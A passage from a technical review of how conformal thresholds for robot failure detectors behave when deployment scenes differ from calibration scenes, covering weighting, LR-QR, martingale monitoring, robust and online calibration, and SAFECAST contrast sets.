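More calibration data can't remove the leakage either. Pournaderi proves that for a leakage of 1.25 percentage points at α = 0.05, there is a problem on which every threshold rule that uses only the reduced features misses its target by at least one percentage point, even with unlimited calibration data. However, in the simulation where 37.8% of the prediction sets were infinite, a one-dimensional sketch reduced that share to 8.0%, with average coverage of 92.3% against a target of 90%.

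The sketch has to keep the right information, and a random one usually doesn't. In Pournaderi's Gaussian model, a random projection from 512 features to 10 keeps on average 2% of the squared shift. In the example with 512 shifted features, d would fall from 5.12 to about 0.1, and the effective sample size would be 90% of the calibration set. It would be that high because the weights ignore most of the change. But the projection also keeps only 2% of the squared signal that predicts the outcome.

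In another version of the method, the failure score still uses all the features and only the weights use the sketch Z. The leakage then depends on how the distribution of the score changes given Z. For a failure detector, this suggests training a model on separate source rollouts to predict the typical peak score and the chance of success from the first image. A simple classifier can then estimate weights based on these two numbers, and the weights are valid if the numbers capture everything in the image that affects scores and success. Nobody appears to have tried this on a robot, and the model's predictions are least reliable in unfamiliar rooms, where they would be needed.

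X could also come from the policy's own encoder, the part of the network that turns images into features. The policy chooses its movements from these features, so a difference that the encoder discards can't change the first movement. It can still affect the rest of the rollout, for example if the encoder discards information about how slippery the worktop is and the cup slides. The failure score may also depend on such a difference if it uses a separate image network.

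An encoder improves overlap only if it discards information, because an invertible transformation leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged (*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, 2023). Many encoders also keep hundreds of features. In the wildlife-camera test, weights fitted on such features brought average coverage close to its target. Weights worked less well on microscope images of cells in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025). The weights came from a logistic regression on a pretrained network's features, and coverage missed its 90% target by 4.03 percentage points on average, compared with 5.36 points without weights.

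### Estimating extreme ratios in steps

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, address a different part of the problem, the difficulty of learning an extreme ratio from samples. When there is a large gap between two distributions, which they call a density chasm, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate the ratio poorly, because many different ratios separate the samples equally well. In one example, they compared a very narrow Gaussian with a wide one, using a classifier with a single adjustable parameter. Its estimate was still far off with 10,000 samples, and increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

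Their solution is to build a chain of intermediate data sets between the two groups. Applied to image embeddings, it has three steps.

1. Pair each source embedding at random with a new one. Mix them by adding √(1 − c²) times the source embedding to c times the new one, and let c rise from 0 to 1 in several steps. Each value of c gives one intermediate data set.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish each data set from its neighbour, and convert its output into a ratio. These tasks are harder for the classifier, so its mistakes carry more information about the ratio.
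3. Multiply the ratios along the chain. The intermediate distributions cancel, which leaves the ratio between new and source scenes.

Each classifier learns from different data, but after training they all evaluate the same photograph. Rhodes and colleagues found no problem with this in their experiments but say the question deserves more analysis. *Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification* (2021) reports a large improvement on a two-dimensional task with four and nine intermediate distributions, and replaces the chain with a continuous path. But according to *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024), the method still fails to learn the distribution of image data sets more complicated than MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

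The method helps less with setting a threshold than its accuracy suggests. Rhodes and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers typically work well up to a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 20 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). The average of w² over the source scenes equals the average of w over the new scenes. The logarithm of that average is at least the average of log w over the new scenes, which is the divergence. The effective share of the calibration set is therefore at most exp(−divergence). At 3 nats, this is no more than 5%. At 20 nats, 500 million calibration rollouts would count as at most about one.

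So when developers need a chain of classifiers to estimate the ratio, even the exact ratio would leave them with no usable calibration set. With accurate weights, they would still see that the threshold should be infinite, which a poor estimate might hide.

### Fitting a threshold without estimating the weights

LR-QR, a method by Joshi and colleagues, fits a threshold h(x) that varies with the image features, without estimating the ratio as a separate step. It starts from quantile regression, which uses the pinball loss. If a calibration rollout's peak is above the threshold, the loss is (1 − α) times the distance between them, and if it is below, the loss is α times the distance. At α = 0.05, a peak one unit above the threshold adds 19 times as much loss as a peak one unit below it, which pushes the threshold up to the 95th percentile.

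The idea is easiest to see if the weights w(x) are known. Suppose the threshold has the form κ·w(x), and choose the number κ that minimizes the average pinball loss over the source scenes. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to κ is zero, which means that

E_source[w(X) · (1 if the peak is at most κ·w(X), otherwise 0)] = 1 − α.

Multiplying by w turns an average over the source data into an average over the new scenes, so this equation means that the false-alarm rate in the new scenes is α.

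When the weights are unknown, LR-QR minimizes

E_source[pinball loss of h] + λ · (β² · E_source[h²] − 2β · E_new[h]),

where β is a scaling factor that the method fits along with h, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from a constant, the expression in parentheses is the average squared difference between β·h and w. Like the least-squares methods for fitting weights, it needs only averages over source and new photographs. The penalty pulls the threshold function towards the shape of the ratio without anyone computing the ratio.

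The guarantee holds if a weighted sum of the features can represent w. Otherwise, coverage can fall short by up to 1 − α times the average absolute error of the best such approximation. Further error terms shrink as the data grow, but for a fixed λ, the part that depends on labeled data falls only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many calibration rollouts. The constants are unspecified.

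Joshi and colleagues tested LR-QR on the microscope images, which came from 51 laboratory experiments that differed in lighting and cell shape. The task was to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells had received. They used a network trained on 37 of the experiments and treated each of the other 14 in turn as the new domain, calibrating on labeled images from the remaining 13. The target was 90% coverage.

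| Method | Average distance from 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| LR-QR | 1.56 points |
| Doubly robust method | 2.62 points |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 4.03 points |
| Distributionally robust method | 5.25 points |
| No correction | 5.36 points |

LR-QR's prediction sets were about as large as those of the other methods, so it didn't achieve its coverage by being more cautious. The distances include coverage both above and below 90%, which a detector's developers would weigh differently because one means missed failures and the other false alarms.

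A second test used 127 variables to predict crime rates in 1,994 US communities. The source set held the communities where a racial group's share of the population was at or below the median, and the new set held the rest. LR-QR again stayed closer to the target than the other methods. But the two sets don't overlap in that share, so the theory doesn't explain the result if the share is among the inputs.

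The method would be hard to transfer to a robot with 50 successful rollouts. A weighted sum of 512 features has more coefficients than there are rollouts, so the threshold can fit every calibration peak exactly, and only the penalty limits this overfitting. The threshold is also finite everywhere, so the detector could still raise alarms in a kitchen with unseen wallpaper, but its threshold there would be an extrapolation, and the method would not flag it as one.

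### Limiting the ratio by design

If developers control what changes, they can keep the ratio small from the start. Prinster and colleagues do this for a new policy with their method, Conformal Policy Control. It needs a safe policy whose rate of harmful actions is already at or below the tolerated level α, and labeled data from that policy. A number β then limits how much likelier the new policy may make any action. The constrained policy is proportional to

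min(π_new(a | x), β · π_safe(a | x)).

The constrained policy matches the safe policy when β is small and the new policy when β is large. The method starts with the smallest β and raises it gradually. At each value, it weights the safe policy's data by the likelihood ratio and computes the weighted rate of harm, treating the next action as harmful and giving it the largest share of the weight it could have. It keeps the last β before this rate exceeds α. To act, it draws actions from one of the two policies and rejects some at random so that the accepted ones follow the constrained policy.

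The harm rate is at most α plus a term that grows with instability, which is how much the chosen β would change if one calibration example were different. In tests on three tabular data sets, where the method chose which examples to learn from, it kept violations at the target of 20%. In a test on designing artificial sequences, over 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals broke the constraints, and the method reduced this share to the chosen level. These experiments used approximate weights because the exact ones require too much computation.

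For a failure detector, the same limit could keep a retrained policy close to the one that produced the calibration rollouts. The limit would have to be strict, because the likelihood ratios of individual decisions multiply over a rollout. Even if each decision is at most 1.1 times as likely as before, a rollout of 28 decisions can have a weight of about 14. The method assumes that the distribution of situations stays the same, so it doesn't correct for new kitchens.

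A company could apply the same principle when choosing which kitchens get robots. It would accept every kitchen whose weight w(x) is at most some limit B, and accept any other kitchen with probability B/w(x). In the tidy-and-cluttered example with B = 3, it would accept every tidy kitchen and half of the cluttered ones. The accepted kitchens have weights of 0.63 (tidy) and 4.29 (cluttered) instead of 0.44 and 6, and a finite threshold at α = 0.05 requires about 82 calibration rollouts instead of 114. A kitchen of an unseen type has infinite weight, so the rule never accepts it. However, 30% of the kitchens get no robot, and the company still has to estimate w(x) well enough to apply the rule.

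### Transferring calibration with paired images

Doula covers the case where developers can photograph the same thing in two ways. For example, a robot maker that replaces a camera could mount the old and new cameras side by side and record pairs of images without labeling them. A network learns from these pairs to make images from the old camera look like images from the new one. The developers then convert their labeled calibration images and set the threshold from scores on the converted versions.

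The conversion is imperfect, and Doula proposes two corrections. The first uses a domain classifier to weight the converted images towards the real new ones. The gap between converted and real images is usually smaller than the original gap, so the weights are more even. The second compares how uncertain the classifier is on real and converted images, adds a safety margin for the limited number of images, and subtracts this adjusted gap from α. If the adjusted gap exceeds α, Doula sets the threshold at the largest calibration score instead of infinity.

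The tests used image classification. In Tiny-ImageNet-C, the new images were corrupted copies of the source photographs. In a satellite data set, the source images came from radar and the new ones were color photographs. The table gives coverage for a 90% target, with the average number of labels per prediction set in parentheses.

| Calibration | Corrupted photographs, all conditions | Corrupted photographs, strong noise and blur | Radar to color |
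|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled new images (for comparison) | 90% (70) | 89.9% (77) | 89% (1.02) |
| Converted images | 90% (70) | 89.8% (77) | 90% (1.04) |
| Converted images, stricter α | 93% (86) | 93.0% (92) | 99% (2.51) |
| Converted images, weighted | 90% (70) | 89.7% (77) | 90% (1.03) |
| Weights without conversion | 93% (89) | 96.5% (120) | 100% (2.87) |

Weighting without conversion kept coverage above the target, but with much larger prediction sets. For a failure detector, this corresponds to a high threshold that misses more failures. Nearly all the improvement in these tests came from conversion, and its quality matters a great deal. On the corrupted photographs, the effective sample size of the weights after conversion was 13% of the sample with a briefly trained network, and 92% after longer training that also pushed the classifier to give the same predictions on real and converted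 images.

The method assumes that both images in a pair have the same label, as a photograph and its blurred copy do. This may not hold for a robot's rollout, because the policy chooses actions based on the camera images. If the new camera feeds only the failure detector, the rollout would have gone the same way with either camera, so developers can convert the recorded images and recompute the peak scores. If the new camera also feeds the policy, the robot may move differently, and the old rollouts would then no longer show what a successful rollout looks like.

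Such pairs can't come from two different kitchens, because no rollout takes place in both. Developers could create them in a source kitchen by photographing the same worktop under several lamps or against several backgrounds. These pairs would cover the changes the developers thought of, as long as the policy's movements don't depend on those changes.

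## When the new scene changes more than the mix of conditions

Weights correct for changes in how often each condition X occurs in the new scenes, but they cannot correct a conditional shift, which is a change in what happens under the same X. Such a shift breaks the invariance condition, and it can happen in several ways in a kitchen or hospital ward.

- **A slippery table.** The new worktops have a coat of wax that photographs don't show. Cups slide when the gripper touches them, the robot has to grasp again, and even successful rollouts reach higher peak scores.
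- **A moved camera.** A technician remounts the camera 10 cm higher. If X is a list of scene descriptors, X stays the same, but a novelty score now receives every frame from an unfamiliar angle. In the simulated bump that Xu and colleagues tested, the camera moved partway through the rollout, so the first image would not have shown the change either.
- **New lighting that X omits.** X records clutter but not light, and the policy hesitates under the new lamps. This can change both the scores and the success rate.
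- **A different instruction.** In simulated tasks, Rajaprakash and colleagues told a policy to put a bowl anywhere except on the plate, instead of on the plate. Its success rate fell from over 90% to about 50%. An X that contains only the first image would leave out the instruction.

### Perfect weights on a waxed worktop

Suppose the peak scores of successful rollouts follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 on tidy tables and 2 on cluttered ones. As before, 10% of the source tables and 60% of the new ones are cluttered. The developers know the weights exactly and have enough calibration rollouts that sampling error is negligible. At α = 0.05, the threshold is 2.27 without weights and 3.38 with them. Now suppose wax on the new worktops raises the peak score of every successful rollout by 1.

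| False-alarm rate in the new scenes | Dry worktops | Waxed worktops |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 24% | 50% |
| Perfect weights | 5% | 21% |

The weights still help on waxed worktops because they correct for the change in clutter, but the false-alarm rate is four times the nominal 5%. Bringing it back to 5% would require a threshold of 4.38.

More photographs would not help, because waxed and dry kitchens produce the same photographs. Any procedure that uses only photographs and source rollouts therefore sets the same threshold for both. In *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, Ai and Ren (2024) distinguish a shift in X, which can be identified without outcomes from the new population, from a shift in the outcome given X, which can't.

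### Checks before deployment

Developers can compute three warning signs from the weights and photographs alone: the effective sample size, the domain classifier's accuracy on held-out scenes, and the share of new photographs, excluding those used to fit the weights, that get an infinite threshold. If the effective sample size is in single digits, another calibration set could give a very different threshold. A classifier accuracy of 80% is already a bad sign, as the Gaussian example showed.

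When α is small, a fourth useful number is the average weight of the new scenes with the largest weights. In Pournaderi's running example, the effective sample size is high, at about 83% of the calibration set, but the 5% of the new population with the largest weights has an average weight of 5.2. If the highest scores all came from that group, a 5% threshold would be only about as precise as one from a calibration set a fifth the size.

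A conditional shift does not change any of these numbers, so you cannot use them to detect it. In the wax example with 200 calibration rollouts, the effective sample size is about 53, the best possible classifier is 75% accurate, and no threshold is infinite, whether the worktop is dry or waxed.

Only outcomes from the new scenes can show the difference. The developers could record 20 successful rollouts there and count false alarms. If the true rate is 5%, four or more alarms occur only 1.6% of the time. If it is 21%, they occur about 65% of the time, so a test with a cutoff of four alarms would miss the wax about a third of the time. But 20 successes from the new scenes are also enough to set a 5% threshold there without weights. A labeled test before deployment therefore makes most sense when the developers can collect fewer than 19 successes and want to rule out a very large shift.

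Counting alarms without labels also can't show whether the false-alarm rate has risen. If the robot succeeds half the time and the detector catches 90% of failures, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 21% increases the share of rollouts with an alarm from 47.5% to about 56%. A drop in the success rate from 50% to about 41% would cause the same increase with the false-alarm rate still at 5%.

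### Betting against the weights

Once the robots are at work, labeled outcomes arrive one at a time, and the developers want to know as soon as possible if the threshold has stopped working. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) propose a monitor for this in *WATCH*. It is meant for deployed prediction models in general, and they did not test it on robots. It uses a martingale, which here is a running total that on average neither rises nor falls as long as the distribution of outcomes given X is unchanged and the weights are correct.

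The monitor for a failure detector would send the developers a message, called a warning here to distinguish it from the detector's alarms.

1. After each successful rollout, compute a weighted p-value. Add up the shares of the calibration rollouts with higher peaks, then add the new rollout's own share multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Imagine a bettor who starts with one dollar and bets on each p-value before seeing it. The bettor chooses ε = −1 to bet on low p-values, 1 to bet on high ones, or 0 to sit out.
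3. Multiply the bettor's wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5).
4. Issue a warning if the wealth ever reaches c dollars.

If the assumption holds, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bet on low values multiplies the wealth by 1.4 when p is 0.1 and by 0.6 when p is 0.9, and the average factor over all p-values is 1. No strategy that chooses each bet using only past p-values can increase the expected wealth. Ville's inequality, a standard result about martingales, limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches c dollars to 1/c, however long the monitoring lasts. With c = 100, the chance of ever issuing a false warning is at most 1%.

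If successful rollouts score higher than the weighted calibration set predicts, the p-values are too low on average, and a bettor who bets on low values makes money. In the wax example, the average p-value is about 0.31, and a bettor who always bets on low values typically turns one dollar into 100 after about 32 successful rollouts. A bettor who initially divides the dollar among the three choices of ε needs about 40. Prinster and colleagues also divide the money among three bets, but they move some of it between the bets over time. If nearly every success scores above the whole calibration set, as on Xu and colleagues' real robot, each success multiplies the money bet on low values by close to 1.5, and about 15 successes are enough to reach 100 dollars.

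To find out what has changed, Prinster and colleagues run a second martingale that uses only X. In a kitchen, it would compare each new photograph with its nearest neighbours among earlier ones. The first martingale uses equal weights until the second detects a change in X. The method then starts estimating likelihood ratios from the incoming data and switches the first martingale to weighted p-values. Together, the results of the two martingales suggest what caused the change.

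| Martingale on X | Weighted martingale on scores | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No warning | A covariate shift that the weights can handle |
| Detects a change | Warning | A covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| No change | Warning | A conditional shift |

The tests of the benign case used three tabular datasets, on medical expenditure, superconductors and bike rentals. The shift in X began after 500 test points and did not push coverage below its 90% target. An ordinary martingale, which tests only whether the data are exchangeable, still issued unnecessary warnings on all three datasets, while the weighted martingale did not. On shifts that changed how the outcome depends on X, the weighted martingale needed on average 121 to 183 observations to issue a warning, with a 1% limit on false warnings. A method that tracked the error rate directly needed 514 to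 985.

The results on corrupted images were more mixed. The weighted martingale gave about a third as many unnecessary warnings as the ordinary one. But it missed slightly more harmful shifts at mild corruption levels (6.6 against 5.9 on one data set) and fewer only at strong levels.

The diagnosis would work less well for robots in new kitchens. The photographs there differ from the source photographs by design, so the martingale on X would always detect a change. If the worktops were also waxed, the method would attribute the high scores to an extreme covariate shift. Developers could avoid this mistake by comparing the incoming photographs with the new-scene photographs they used to estimate the weights. If these match and the scores are still too high, the cause is either the worktops or the weights. The developers would need to check the classifier before ruling out better weights as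 the remedy.

Small calibration sets cause another problem. The proof that the p-values are independent assumes that each new observation joins the calibration set, but the implementation freezes the set once weighting starts. With 50 rollouts, an unlucky draw makes the p-values slightly too low or too high for as long as the set stays frozen. Over a long deployment, the bettor could profit from this error alone, so the 1/c limit is only approximate.

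The monitor also needs data on which rollouts succeed and how high their scores go when the robot keeps running. An alarm that stops the robot prevents developers from observing either. They can let the robot continue under supervision after some alarms, or at first record alarms without stopping the robot.

### A worst-case allowance

Ai and Ren change the threshold in advance, using weights for the shift in X and a safety margin for the shift in the outcome given X. Their method, weighted robust conformal prediction, assumes that for every X, the outcome distribution in the new population differs from the source distribution by at most ρ (rho), measured by a divergence such as Kullback-Leibler.

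For a failure detector, the threshold is the first peak at which the running sum of shares reaches β instead of 1 − α, where β solves

(1 − α) · log((1 − α)/β) + α · log(α/(1 − β)) = ρ, with β above 1 − α.

This is the version for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Its left side measures how far a false-alarm rate of α is from a false-alarm rate of 1 − β. The argument has three steps.

1. If peak scores given X behaved as in the source scenes, the theorem for weighted thresholds would keep at least a share β of successful peaks at or below the threshold.
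2. Whether a rollout crosses the threshold is a summary of its peak score, and summarizing two distributions never increases the divergence between them. The shares of crossings under old and new behavior therefore also differ by at most ρ.
3. The largest false-alarm rate within that distance of 1 − β is α. The worst-case rate is a concave function of the rate under old behavior, so averaging over different X can't push the overall rate above α.

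With ρ = 0, the equation gives β = 1 − α and the ordinary weighted threshold. At α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, β is about 0.975, so the detector must be set for a false-alarm rate of 2.5% to guarantee at most 5%. A finite threshold then requires 40 calibration rollouts instead of 19 with equal weights, and about 235 instead of 114 for the cluttered tables with a weight of 6.

For Gaussian scores, an allowance of ρ = 0.01 covers a rise in the mean of only 0.14 standard deviations. The wax raises the mean by a full standard deviation, which corresponds to ρ = 0.5. To cover that rise, the detector would have to aim for a false-alarm rate below one in a million, which would take more than a million calibration rollouts even with equal weights. The target is this strict because the method has to protect against every change of that size, including one that puts all the extra probability just above the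 threshold. To protect against the actual change alone, it would only need to raise the threshold by one standard deviation.

The margin also means that errors in the weights can raise the false-alarm rate more. Ai and Ren multiply the total variation distance in the bound by the slope of the worst-case curve. At α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, the slope is about 1.4, so a distance of 0.02 could add almost 3 percentage points to the false-alarm rate.

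The method was tested in a simulation with 50 covariates, 2,000 training points and 2,000 test points. Two of the covariates shifted, and large prediction errors became 1.59 times as likely, which corresponds to ρ = 0.01. By these ratios, perfect weights would leave an error rate of about 13.6% at a 10% target. Unweighted and weighted conformal prediction both missed the target in the simulation. The robust version had almost exactly 90% coverage when the developers' ρ matched the true one. An older robust method, which treats the change in X as part of the worst case, often gave infinite intervals.

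The methods ranked in the same order on three real data sets with an 80% target. For the first, Ai and Ren generated artificial outcomes for real student data and removed two relevant features to create a hidden shift. For the second, they calibrated on incomes in New York and predicted incomes in South Dakota. For the third, they used a survey on sharing COVID headlines and a later replication of it. Unweighted and weighted prediction fell short of the target on all three, though weights helped somewhat on the incomes and the headlines. The robust version came close to the target over a wide range of ρ.

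The 5% guarantee depends on ρ, which is hard to choose because photographs give no information about it. Ai and Ren suggest either estimating an upper limit from a small labeled sample of the new population or computing thresholds for several values of ρ and weighing robustness against usefulness.

### Moving the threshold after each rollout

Online threshold adjustment makes no assumption about how the scenes differ. It raises the threshold after a false alarm and lowers it slightly after a quiet success. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, use this rule to help robots decide when to be careful. (They are a different group from the one behind the surgical detector.) Applied to a failure detector, the update after each successful rollout is

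new threshold = old threshold + η · (e − α),

where e is 1 if the rollout set off an alarm and 0 if it didn't, and η (eta) is the step size. At α = 0.05 and η = 1, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.95 and each quiet success lowers it by 0.05. The threshold stays level when one success in 20 sets off an alarm.

The bound follows from adding up these steps. Over W successful rollouts, the total change in the threshold equals η · W times the difference between the actual false-alarm rate and α. If all scores lie between 0 and B, the threshold can't rise by more than B + η, so

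false-alarm rate over W rollouts ≤ α + (B + η)/(ηW).

This holds for any sequence of scores, even one that an adversary picks. Huang and colleagues set η to a tenth of the estimated largest score, which makes the extra term 11/W. At α = 0.05, the limit is 16% over 100 successes and 6.1% over 1,000. A larger step lowers the limit but makes the threshold jump more after every false alarm.

The guarantee no longer holds for each individual rollout. The false-alarm rate could be 100% during the first week in a new kitchen and nearly zero for months afterwards, and still average 5% in the long run. A company with hundreds of robots that share one threshold may record 1,000 successes in a day, but a single hospital robot may take a year.

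In the main experiment, a simulated car on a four-lane highway switched from a fast policy to a cautious one when the predicted closeness of other cars, plus the adjustable margin, crossed a limit. The researchers trained both policies at 20 to 30 meters per second and then allowed speeds up to 40 meters per second. Each run ended after a crash or 40 seconds. The fast policy drove for an average of 19.4 seconds and the switching policy for 37.8 seconds. The switching policy was slower, at 24 meters per second against 35.

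The car received feedback automatically, because it could compare each prediction with the true distance three steps later. Huang and colleagues state that their method needs such feedback. Their guarantee for a robot that reacts to the margin also assumes it is "eventually safe", meaning that its predictions become accurate enough if it stays cautious for long enough.

A failure detector gets feedback only once per rollout, and an alarm can prevent that feedback by ending the rollout early. If every alarm stops the robot and the operator records the rollout as a failure, no success ever counts as a false alarm. Each success without an alarm then lowers the threshold by 0.05, and nothing raises it again. Eventually the detector stops almost every rollout. The method therefore needs someone who can judge whether a stopped rollout would have succeeded, or a robot that sometimes continues after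 an alarm.

### Calibrating on deliberately altered scenes

In SAFECAST, Rajaprakash and colleagues add rollouts with deliberately altered scenes or instructions, which they call contrast sets, to the SAFE probe's training data, to the calibration rollouts that set the threshold, or to both.

In simulation, the visual changes were distractor objects. On a real Franka arm, they also included cluttered backgrounds, unfamiliar objects and different arrangements. A language model wrote three paraphrases of each simulated instruction, and some real-robot instructions also contained negations or mentioned distractors. For the probe's training set, the researchers rejected any altered rollout in which the robot's hand followed nearly the same path as in one already accepted. They compared successes only with successes and failures only with failures.

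The calibration sets on the real robot were small. For the policy π0, they contained 14 successes from unaltered scenes and 9 from altered ones, and for π0-FAST, 19 and 12. In simulation, the counts were 45 and 53 for π0 and 42 and 23 for OpenVLA. All three policies are vision-language-action models.

The tests used shifts that were stronger than those in the contrast sets, or at least different. The simulated tests used 2,406 rollouts from LIBERO-Plus, an altered version of the benchmark that supplied the source scenes. The real-world tests included new tasks, unfamiliar objects, clutter, changed lighting and changed starting positions. The table shows averages over 30 random seeds and nominal levels from 10% to 90%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected.

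| Policy | F1, always raising an alarm | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | ROC-AUC, SAFE | ROC-AUC, SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every column of the results table. Its ROC-AUC gains were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, except on OpenVLA, where the gain was largest. But on the real robot with π0, a detector that always raises an alarm had a higher F1 than either method, because about 58% of the test rollouts failed.

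Several ROC-AUC values are below 0.5, but here that doesn't mean that the detectors rank rollouts worse than chance, because Rajaprakash and colleagues measure the area under only part of the ROC curve. An ordinary ROC curve plots the share of failures detected against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls from above every score to below every score, so the false-alarm rate runs from 0 to 1. Theirs includes only the points at nominal levels from 10 to 90%. A detector that raised alarms at random, at exactly the nominal rates, would score 0.4, and one that raised false alarms at those rates but caught every failure would score 0.8. A detector that always raises an alarm has only one point on the curve, so it scores 0.

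For π0 in simulation, this measure gives the false-alarm rate. The researchers report that the probes for this policy caught every failure at almost every nominal level. The curve is then flat at a height of 1, so the area equals the false-alarm rate at the 90% level minus the rate at the 10% level. With every failure caught and a test set of 1,546 successes and 860 failures, the published F1 scores also give the number of false alarms, 1,720 · (1/F1 − 1). The two calculations agree to within a percentage point.

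| Nominal level | False-alarm rate, SAFE | False-alarm rate, SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 7% |
| 5% | 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 27% | 13% |

Adding altered rollouts roughly halved the false alarms in changed scenes, but at the nominal 5% level the false alarm rate was still twice what was intended. At the 10% level, adding them only to the training data or only to the calibration set lowered the rate to about 15%, so either step alone gave most of the benefit.

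The real robot with π0 had the opposite problem. At a nominal level of 5%, the best F1 of any version was 0.41, so that version detected at most about a third of the failures, unless its alarms were correct less often than random ones.

The researchers also altered the lighting, used red, blue and marble tabletops, and gave instructions in the passive voice or with more negations. Pools with all these changes usually did worse than pools with only distractors and paraphrases, although they raised the ROC-AUC for π0. Simulated training data were more useful. A probe trained in simulation and calibrated on altered real rollouts had an F1 of 0.52 on the real robot, against 0.48 for a probe that used only real data.

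Rajaprakash and colleagues do not claim that the altered rollouts are exchangeable with those in new scenes, and they say that detection may get worse under changes that the contrast sets don't cover. Their method assumes that developers can guess the relevant changes and mix them in roughly the right proportions. *VLA-Scope* (2026) builds such a guess into the score. It predicts a category of shift from the first image and the instruction, and uses that category as one of the inputs to its failure predictor. This would not help with wax, which neither the image nor the instruction shows.

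Developers who anticipate wax can account for it by waxing some source worktops. If half of the calibration rollouts in the earlier example came from waxed worktops, the weighted threshold would rise from 3.38 to about 4.06, and the false-alarm rate in new kitchens that are all waxed would fall from 21% to about 9%. Weighting by clutter can't remove the remaining excess false alarms, because X doesn't record which worktops are waxed.
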